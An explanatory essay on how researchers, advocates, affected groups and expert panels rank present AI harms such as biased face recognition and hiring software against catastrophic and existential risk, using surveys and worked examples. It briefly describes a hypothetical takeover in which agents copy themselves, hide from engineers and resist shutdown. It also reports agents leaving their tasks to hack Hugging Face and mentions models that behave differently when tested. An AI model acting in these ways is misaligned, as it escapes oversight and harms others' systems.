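# How different communities rank near-term AI harms against catastrophic and existential risk

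## The risks being compared and what ranking them means

People who study, build or live with artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers matter most. Some point to harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software and lost jobs. Others fear that more capable systems will cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Still others worry mainly that the people who own or control AI might use it to take power and keep it. This disagreement exists within universities, AI companies, civil rights organisations, trade unions and legislatures, and it influences which laws politicians write and which research funders pay for.

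### Three dangers

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do or will probably do within a few years, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance and job loss. An example is a tenant-screening program that scores Black applicants below white applicants with the same finances.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins the lives of very large numbers of people. Existential risk, a narrower category, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Either could result from an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might, for example, copy themselves onto outside computers, hide from their engineers and acquire so much money and machinery that nobody can switch them off. This scenario remains hypothetical,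 although agents in a 2026 episode involving OpenAI allegedly left their assigned tasks and went after unrelated targets, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A catastrophe could also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

In a power grab, a small group of people uses AI to seize or entrench power without legitimate consent. For example, a president who loses an election might stay in office by using drones and automated police that obey orders human soldiers would refuse. Power concentration is the wider process by which wealth and control become concentrated among a few people, whether or not anyone plots to seize power. Surveys tend not to separate the two. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24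 AI risks. One item covered both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who marked it might have been thinking of a coup or a monopoly.

Near-term and catastrophic harms also overlap. The same experts gave inequality and unemployment a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. A probability of "AI catastrophe" means little without knowing the threshold for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues set it at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They contrast this with a forecasting tournament that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and they report that tournament estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

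### Who takes part in the dispute

An affected group is a set of people who share a trait or occupation for which AI-linked discrimination or job loss is documented or credibly expected, such as Black Americans or call-centre staff. Statements by organisations that speak for these groups are easier to find than the opinions of the people themselves. Unions are an intermediate case because workers belong to them and often elect their leaders, but a union's official position is still not a poll of its members.

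The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions) to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. Panellists needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions to join. Some surely belong to affected groups, but their professional judgement about who is vulnerable can't stand in for those groups' own ranking of the risks.

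Two research communities supply most of the arguments. AI ethics focuses on present injustice and accountability, while AI safety focuses on preventing severe harm from advanced systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning that the papers kept to their own subject. Only 32 showed what they call radical confrontation, an active effort to discredit the other side, which was more common in ethics papers. Open conflict is therefore a very small part of the published research. The two fields also share problems, including opaque systems, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance.

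Individuals can also belong to more than one community or share the concerns of several. A Black software engineer who belongs to a union and publishes on AI safety would fit four of the five. When the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, Gary Marcus opposed it in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay he wrote with state representatives. He objected both that the ban would block protection against discriminatory lending and that it would void laws holding AI companies liable for catastrophic damage.

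### From the extinction statement to the calls for a slower pace

The dispute reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The release also called it crucial to address the harms people already feel, but this point was missing from much of the later argument.

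Objections came at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and TechTarget's *A look at risk of extinction from AI statement* reported that some people wanted society to deal with existing AI bias instead. The word "instead" presupposes that the two concerns compete. That assumption underlies the distraction hypothesis, which is the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern or resources away from near-term harms.

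Three years later, the companies went further than a one-sentence statement. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and asked for the government to have the power to halt dangerous development. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) may become, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts his position with that of Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders,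 who want to outlaw superintelligence.

### Four meanings of "ranking"

A claim that the public, Black Americans, or AI researchers "rank" one danger above another can rest on any of four questions: how worried people are about each danger, how likely they think it is, how bad they think it would be, and which they think should be dealt with first. Surveys ask all four, and commentators often report the answers as if they all measured the same thing.

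Survey questions about existential risk show how much judgments of likelihood and priority can differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used two wordings from earlier surveys. The likelihood question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%. The priority question asks whether people agree with the May 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed. The two surveys polled different people, but one person could consistently give both answers, because a 5% chance of extinction is enough to make a risk a priority. The statement doesn't compare extinction with discrimination, so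 agreeing with it doesn't show which of the two a respondent would rank higher.

One hypothetical respondent is a claims clerk at an insurance company who has twice been turned down for a job after a program screened her application.

| Question | Biased hiring software | AI takeover | Power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry (0 to 10) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| Harm if it happens (0 to 10) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
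| What government should tackle | second | third | first |

She worries most about the software because it has already harmed her. She is more frightened of a takeover than of a power grab, though she thinks a takeover is less likely. Either would be far worse than a missed job if it happened. But she wants the government to address the power grab first, because she thinks a captured government wouldn't fix the other problems. Her answers rank the dangers in four different orders, and each danger comes first in at least one, so a campaigner for any of the three causes could quote her honestly.

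Saeri and colleagues cite a risk management standard that advises weighting impact by likelihood. On the clerk's numbers, that gives 3.8 for the software (0.95 × 4), 1.6 for the power grab and 0.5 for takeover. But her impact scale stops at 10. If she counted deaths instead, and assumed that a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, a 5% chance would mean 400 million expected deaths, and takeover would rank far above the other risks. The choice of scale, made before she answers, therefore determines which risk comes first. Neither calculation includes how easily anyone could fix each problem, which a sensible order of priorities needs. Saeri and colleagues name this as a gap in their own study.

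Surveys also differ in whether they ask people to rate each risk separately or to pick between risks, which is called a forced choice. Suppose 80 of 100 people say they are "very concerned" about discrimination and 80 say the same about takeover. The ratings show a tie. A forced choice might split the same people 65 to 35, because many who gave both risks the top rating still had a preference that the ratings couldn't capture. But the 65 to 35 split alone wouldn't show that most people on each side were also very concerned about the other risk.

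Something similar appears in the expert data. The five most severe risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, a range so narrow that it hardly ranks them. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts had to name their top three concerns. Part of that difference may come from the study's design, since experts rated severity only in fields they knew but chose their top three from the whole list. The severity score also reflects likelihood, because each expert spread 100 points over outcomes from negligible to catastrophic.

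Elections force people to choose between issues more than any questionnaire does. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, but that AI was not among the top three issues in the 2026 midterm elections.

### Reading a result for one group

Much of the evidence on affected groups comes from results for one part of a survey's sample, which are less precise than the headline figures, often by a lot. The margin of error gives the range around a survey result within which the true figure probably lies. At the usual 95% level, for a share near one half, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of people who answered. With 185 respondents, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. If 50% of them name discrimination as the greater danger, the true share could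 plausibly be anything from 43% to 57%.

Comparisons have larger margins of error than single percentages. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that when people choose between two options, an error that raises one side's share lowers the other's, so the margin on the gap between them is about double. For 185 people that margin is about 14 points, so a 57 to 43 split is only just distinguishable from an even one, if at all. When comparing those 185 people with the 700 white respondents in the same poll, the two groups' margins combine as √(7.2² + 3.7²), or about 8 points, so a smaller gap between the groups may well be due to chance.

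Weighting widens the margin of error further. Pollsters count some respondents for more and others for less so that the sample matches the population. The Catholic League, in *Inadequate surveys*, complained about a Pew sample of 184 Catholics with a stated margin of 8.2 points. Without weighting, the margin would have been 7.2 points, and a margin of 8.2 is what about 143 unweighted interviews would give. Pew Research Center now withholds a subgroup estimate if it rests on fewer than 100 interviews, or if its effective sample (the equivalent number of unweighted interviews) is below 50.

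An ordinary poll of a thousand Americans reaches only about 130 Black respondents, according to Mother Jones' *Why Don’t Polls Have More Information About Black Voters?*. Pollsters can address this by oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population, then weighting them back down in the national total. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results*, one survey included 291 Hispanic respondents and a later one of almost the same overall size included 543. By the formula above, that cuts the margin of error for Hispanic adults from 5.7 points to 4.2. Most polls don't oversample because it costs money.

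A large subgroup can still give misleading results if the wrong people are in it. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* describes an election survey in which 5,157 people said they had given blood. Men made up 53% of this group, compared with 46% of donors in blood centres' records. In the same survey, 13.5% of self-reported crime victims were Black, compared with 26% in FBI data. Margins of error don't account for such mismatches, which are a concern for any poll that identifies "workers who lost a job to AI" by asking people whether they did. Online panels that almost anyone can join have a related weakness. Pew compared nine of them with its own randomly recruited panel and reported widespread errors in the estimates for Black and Hispanic people. YouGov, a polling company, quoted this finding in its response to the test.

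## The case for putting present harms first

The best-known advocates of putting present harms first are researchers who documented faults in commercial AI systems. One of them, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased and intrusive AI. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she uses the word "excoded" for people whom AI systems harm or could harm. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), an excerpt from the book, gives examples: a hospital's triage software leaves a patient without care, a lender's algorithm denies a loan, a screening program rejects a résumé. Buolamwini supports a ban on autonomous weapons and doesn't object to preventing lethal AI, but she disputes the idea that the industry is on a path to sentient systems that will destroy humankind.

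Timnit Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google until the company forced her out in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the perspective of the people most likely to be harmed by it, as Fortune (2022) reported. Within days of the pause letter's appearance in March 2023, Gebru and three co-authors of the disputed paper, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, wrote a reply, which DAIR (2023) published. They accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but criticized it for raising fears about imagined "powerful digital minds" while omitting the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training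 data and be held accountable for what their products do.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar argument. Its leaders, Myers West and Kak, contrasted the extinction statement with cases in which algorithms had wrongly denied people health coverage or kept them in custody.

These advocates have mostly held their position since. In February 2026 the AI Now Institute published an interview in which Gebru criticized attempts to build one giant model for every purpose, a model she calls a "machine god". In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked Senator Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. That spring, Buolamwini was still talking about bias, as well as data brokers and algorithmic scoring, in *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System*, an interview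 with Bovell (2026).

### Faces, arrests and job applications

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin type and sex. Overall accuracy hid most of the differences between groups. IBM's program got about 12% of all faces wrong, but it erred on 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and misjudged about a fifth of darker-skinned women. A program from Face++, a Chinese company, did best on darker-skinned men, so skin colour alone didn't explain the errors.

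The error rates in *Gender Shades* are now out of date. IBM cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to about 4%, according to Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI*. When a second audit found similar faults in Amazon's product, an Amazon vice-president tried to discredit the audit. Other researchers defended it, including Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the pause letter. Buolamwini says that every US company she audited has stopped selling facial recognition to the police, though police forces can still buy it from other companies. *Gender Shades* tested how accurately software guessed a person's sex. Matching a face to a name is a different task, so the study can't show how often police software misidentifies someone.

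In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his two young daughters after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security camera still of a shop thief. Three years later the same department wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and had contractions in a holding cell. Buolamwini described both arrests to Syed (2023), in *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, and named three other people whom police had wrongly arrested: Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid. Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. Detroit settled in June 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

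The clause about line-ups matters because a line-up can turn a false match into an arrest. Suppose the police search ten million photographs with a program that wrongly matches one face in a million. The search will return about ten innocent people who resemble the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the database, it will return nobody else. A detective puts one of them in a line-up, and the witness reasonably picks the person who looks most like the culprit. The line-up isn't an independent check on the match, because the software selected that person for the same resemblance.

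Hiring cases are harder to bring, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use software from Workday. He says that all of them rejected him, and he blames the software. His suit relies on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a selection method can be unlawful because it screens out one group far more than another, even if nobody intended it to. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that they suspect a problem when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a program passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, which is below that threshold.

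In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, which leaves more of it to private suits like this one.

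### Present harm is certain

Buolamwini writes that existing systems are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". Taken literally, this can't be right, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but modest one. Calling the present harm "certain" is also inaccurate, because Williams's arrest has already happened and a policy can only prevent future arrests like it. Those are a matter of probability too, although past cases provide evidence of how likely they are.

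A better version of the argument is that people can find the cause of a present harm, try a fix and check whether it worked. IBM's error rate fell from 34.7% to about 4% after an audit identified the problem. Nobody can test remedies for human extinction this way. The estimates are also very uncertain. In the forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, the figures for a catastrophe by 2030 differed by a factor of 35. A funder who distrusts such numbers has a decent reason to prefer work with measurable results. Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Bender made this case in 2023, when they urged policymakers to rely on scholarship about documented harms.

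But the possibility of learning from mistakes also counts against the argument. Society can use some trial and error on harms it can correct later, but if a harm would leave nobody to correct it, society has to prevent it at the first attempt and start that work before the evidence is in. People who fear such a harm do not necessarily expect it in the distant future. Brauner and Chan (2023), who also wanted people to discuss present harms, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that many signatories of the extinction statement feared uncontrollable systems within this decade or the following ones.

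Some harms that were hypothetical in 2023 have also since happened. In September 2026, PBS interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, about how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (PBS, 2026). The incident was far less serious than extinction and didn't require a sentient machine. But because it happened, people who give priority to documented harms now have to include agents that break into other people's computers.

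### The worst off have priority

Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee that AI systems often push marginalised communities further to the margins. Mitchell made a related point about the pause letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The principle behind these remarks is known in philosophy as prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. An invented example shows how it affects the ranking of AI risks. Suppose programme A prevents 100 deaths from wrongly denied medical care, 80 of them among the poorest people in a country. Programme B lowers the chance of a disaster by one in ten thousand. The disaster would kill a million people, 300,000 of them equally poor, so programme B also saves 100 lives on average, 30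 of them among the poorest.

If every life counts the same, the programmes tie. If saving one of the poorest counts three times as much, A scores 260 (80 × 3 + 20) and B scores 160 (30 × 3 + 70), so A ranks higher. But if programme B lowered the chance by two in ten thousand, it would score 320 and rank above A. However the victims are distributed, a weight of three can change the comparison by a factor of three at most, which matters a lot when two programmes are close but very little when the underlying estimates differ by a factor of 35.

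The poor would also die in a catastrophe, probably sooner and in greater numbers than people with money and somewhere to go. So concern for the worst off isn't by itself a reason to rank discrimination above AI takeover.

Advocates can answer that their concern is justice, which adding up welfare misses. Detroit's police wronged Williams, and his claim on them was no weaker because some other project would do more good. Buolamwini told Syed that most discussions of AI governance lack redress for people the systems have already harmed. Preventing pandemics would not provide that redress. The appeal to justice seems to me the strongest argument for putting present harms first, but it has a limit.

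 A company that exposes everyone to a small chance of disaster for its own profit wrongs them too, whether or not the disaster arrives.

### What affected people know

The pause letter said that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI. Gebru and her co-authors agreed, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley shouldn't make them either. They wanted a say for migrants at "digital border walls", gig workers, artists, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output. One reason to include these people is fairness, and another is that they may know things that developers don't.

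Philosophers call the second idea standpoint theory. Sandra Harding, one of its main exponents, argued that research should start from the lives of people with little power, because they run into the failures of arrangements that work smoothly for everybody else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI risk assessment. They accuse the field of AI safety of favouring speculative dangers over immediate and unequally distributed ones. Citing Harding, they predict that marginalised groups of researchers will set different priorities, partly because of their standpoints. They give this prediction only one sentence, but their survey partly tests it.

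A survey of people who had published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024, kept 4,260 responses for analysis. About 7.6% of those invited had replied. One question asked respondents to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Of the roughly 670 women who answered, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. This gap fits the prediction, as does the finding that women were more insistent than men that regulators consider effects on different groups.

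Still, 92% of the women named something other than bias. The study gives no breakdown by race, and women who publish AI research are a poor proxy for women who lose jobs or loans to it. Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of all answers, which the authors present as a corrective to the public debate, but bias reached only 4.5%. Another 4.0% concerned the alignment and control of AI systems, and malicious use came first with 10.6%. Among those who considered human-level AI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who didn't.

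Individual cases support the standpoint argument better than the survey does. Around 2011, as a student, Buolamwini programmed a robot to play peekaboo, but it couldn't detect her face. To finish the assignment, she had her pale roommate stand in for her. A light-skinned student with the same robot would not have noticed the problem. Buolamwini also told Syed about a Canadian start-up whose software, trained on the voices of native English speakers to detect early Alzheimer's disease, misclassified some native French speakers as having it. Stanford HAI reports another example from Gebru, in which about 200 people in Nairobi reviewed violent videos for Meta for as little as $1.50 an hour. Many were left with lasting mental trauma, but someone who sees only the cleaned-up product has no reason to think of them.

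Experience of present harms doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how likely an AI takeover is. A woman rejected by a tenant-screening program knows a good deal about tenant screening, but she has no experience of extinction. Defenders can fairly reply that developers have none either, and that they asked for a say and never claimed a veto. That supports including more people in decisions, but it doesn't show how those people would rank the risks. Buolamwini, who has degrees from Oxford and MIT, and Gebru, who worked at Google, both have first-hand experience of what they describe, but their views are no substitute for a poll of Black Americans.

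### Small failures and large ones

Another argument is that institutions that can't stop today's harms won't stop larger ones. Controlling a dangerous AI system would require, at a minimum, that outsiders know what a company has built, that someone independent tests it, that someone is liable for damage, and that an authority can withdraw it. Controlling biased hiring software requires the same four things. If governments can't manage them there, they seem unlikely to manage them for a system that its makers barely understand.

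There is plenty of evidence that the basics are missing. Detroit's police repeated their mistake three years after the Williams arrest. In mid-2025, Buolamwini told Design Matters that the United States still had no federal law on facial recognition. Congress was then considering the ten-year ban on state AI rules that Marcus also opposed. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview from the summer of 2026, Gebru calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She says researchers neglect basic practices such as keeping test questions out of the training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well even if it would do poorly on new ones.

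Gebru's objection to giant models goes further and overlaps with AI safety researchers' concerns more than either side tends to admit. She argues that a system without a defined task can never be safe, because nobody can specify what it should do and then check that it does it. Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI program that doctors use to transcribe their notes. It turned a remark about a necklace into a statement about a knife and several killings. Older speech-recognition software made mistakes too, but it didn't invent passages like that.

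The analogy between small and large harms has weak points. States have avoided nuclear war since 1945 while failing to end housing discrimination, so success with small problems isn't a precondition for success with large ones. Legislators may give a danger that threatens them and their families the attention they never gave the troubles of poor tenants. Some of the tools for addressing the harms also differ. An audit like *Gender Shades* works because a face classifier behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, but safety researchers worry about systems that might not.

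The remaining, more modest argument is that disclosure, independent testing and liability help against both kinds of harm, and that institutions probably get better at using them with practice. An agency that has spent five years auditing hiring software will have staff, legal precedents and some experience with companies that stall. But it won't have a method for catching a deceptive model, which somebody would have to develop separately.

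### "Existential" for one person

In a television interview on 2 May 2023, CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru (CNN, 2023). He replied that their concerns were rather different from his, and that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Mitchell was already upset that Hinton hadn't spoken up when Google ousted Gebru, according to Fortune (2023).

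Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and another former Google employee, responded sharply to the remark. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said she was stunned that anyone could deny that present harms are existential, since Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel them most acutely. She took Hinton to mean "Those aren't existential to me." Similarly, Buolamwini writes in her book that the term "x-risk" (short for existential risk) makes her think of the people whom AI is harming now.

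This changes the definition of existential risk. Hinton meant a risk to humanity as a whole, and a denied transplant doesn't threaten humanity. The new definition also doesn't settle the ranking, because if one person's death is an existential harm, a disaster that kills a million people causes a million such harms.

But some arguments for the new definition don't depend on the word, including one about which deaths to count. Buolamwini borrows the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the ways institutions harm people by keeping them from what they need. "AI systems can kill us slowly," she writes. If an algorithm denies someone care and the patient dies, that death belongs in the total. A count that includes only dramatic deaths, such as a shooting by a robot, will understate present harm, though it's unclear by how much. Plaintiffs suing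 the insurer UnitedHealthcare allege that its software was wrong about 90% of the time, but that figure comes from denials that patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

Another argument starts from the philosopher John Taurek's 1977 claim that harms don't add up across people, because each person loses only his or her own life and nobody suffers the total. On that view, extinction is no worse for any individual than death from denied care. Few philosophers accept Taurek's view, since it implies that a rescuer has no reason to save five strangers rather than one. Even if it were true, it would only put victims of discrimination on a par with victims of a catastrophe.

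Whittaker argues that a speaker's circumstances can affect which risks he takes seriously. A wealthy scientist, for example, is unlikely to lose his home to a tenant-screening program, so he may underrate that danger and overrate the ones that could reach him. This is a good reason to check his judgement against other people's, but it isn't evidence about the size of either risk. One could as easily suspect researchers who built their careers on studying bias of overrating it.

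Hinton's answer on CNN also did not address the interviewer's question, which was whether he should have supported a colleague who was losing her job for raising concerns. He was probably right that a takeover, if it happened, would be worse than anything Gebru had described at Google, but the size of a future catastrophe has no bearing on whether he should have supported her.

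## The case for putting catastrophe first

Hinton's reply on CNN was a short version of the main argument for putting catastrophe first. A disaster that kills everyone would be so much worse than any present harm that even a small chance of it justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. People who accept this argument claim that an extra dollar, or hour of a legislator's time, does more good if it goes towards preventing the disaster, though they don't usually deny that wrongful arrests or biased hiring software are real.

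### Four steps

The argument begins with expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by harm, as in the claims clerk's example. If AI had an illustrative 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths. This is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does, not a prediction of how many people will die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the formula but warns that it only separates likelihood from severity and doesn't supply a value for either.

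Supporters also argue that extinction rules out trial and error because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it, humanity couldn't learn from the mistake. If a patient dies because software denied them care, the death is just as final for that patient, but other people survive to change the software. The irreversibility of extinction is a reason to accept some unnecessary caution, since a government can lift a needless restriction later. But caution can also do permanent harm. If slower AI development delays a cancer drug by two years, patients it could have saved will die in the meantime.

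Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest and most useful tasks. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, graded seven AI companies on their preparedness for existential risk, and none scored above a D, which suggests that the companies neglect it. The subject gets more attention from the public. By September 2026 a columnist was complaining in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that hardly any news site or cable show had left it alone. The low priority that US agencies now give to disparate-impact cases suggests that present harms can also be neglected.

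Finally, extinction would end every other cause, including campaigns against biased lending and for workers' rights. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that losing the last 1% of humanity in a war would be far worse than losing the first 99%, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. But the fact that justice depends on survival doesn't settle how much to spend on survival, just as people need food before they can do anything else but don't spend their whole income on it.

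### A worked example

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and two proposals. One would audit medical software and prevent 20,000 deaths from wrongly denied care. The other would pay for research and inspections that remove one hundredth of the extinction risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.99%. These numbers are invented, and future generations are left out. The expected number of deaths that the catastrophe programme prevents is:

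chance of extinction × share of the risk removed × people alive = 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000

That is 40 times as many as the audits prevent. Now suppose that the foundation counts each death among the poorest tenth of humanity three times, and that all 20,000 patients belong to that tenth. The audits then score 60,000. A tenth of the people the catastrophe programme protects are in that group too, so its score rises to 960,000 (80,000 × 3 + 720,000). The table shows the results under other assumptions.

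| Chance of extinction | Share of risk removed | Deaths prevented | Score with triple weight for the poorest | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 800,000 | 960,000 | Catastrophe, with or without weighting |
| 0.05% | 1% | 40,000 | 48,000 | Catastrophe without weighting, audits with it |
| 0.01% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,600 | Audits, with or without weighting |
| 5% | 0.001% | 4,000 | 4,800 | Audits, with or without weighting |

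Under the assumptions in the top row, the catastrophe programme saves 80,000 of the poorest people on average and the audits save 20,000, so the programme ranks first however much extra weight a moral view gives the poor. If the chance of extinction is 0.05%, the same moral view favours the audits. The bottom row uses 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, and the audits still rank first because the money barely affects the risk. Someone can therefore think extinction is fairly likely and still have good reason to fund work on present harms.

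Nobody has measured how much of the risk a given programme removes, and some programmes may increase it. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to develop AI in a way that avoids catastrophe. Their companies now build many of the systems that safety researchers fear, and founding them may have increased the risk by speeding up a dangerous race.

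### How 272 experts rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. It began in September 2025 with 272 experts, 214 of whom had completed all three rounds by November. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread their 100 points twice, once assuming business as usual until 2030 and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic" precautions. The number of experts with relevant knowledge ranged from 34 to 163, depending on the risk.

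Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results. The table shows five of the higher estimates.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
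| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Precautions lowered every estimate, but environmental harm was still at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. No risk fell below 5%. The panel evidently thought that ordinary measures could almost halve some risks, which is relevant to the unknown share in the worked example. But those measures involve governments and companies in general, and one foundation's contribution would be far smaller.

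These figures estimate the chance of catastrophe, not extinction. The panel's scale counts a loss of more than $100 billion or a "total surveillance state" as a catastrophe, so an expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing one may have had financial losses in mind. In the forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. The panel also looked only five years ahead, to 2030, and many people who fear a takeover expect the danger to be greater after that.

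When the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each drew 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% at most, about half the leading risk's share, but nearly three quarters of the panel left that risk out. One expert instead chose unequal performance across groups, along with misinformation and fraud, because AI systems were already influencing court decisions, organ allocation and medical triage. The panel therefore offers some support for giving severe harms priority, but much less for putting AI takeover above everything else, because the experts worried at least as much about people misusing AI and people gathering power through it.

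The panel considered AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable, giving them median scores of 4 or 5 out of 5, while companies that supply computing power and data got 2 for most risks. It assigned the main responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, so the people most exposed to the risks depend largely on others to reduce them. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, only two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

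There are other reasons to read the probabilities cautiously. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers do. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

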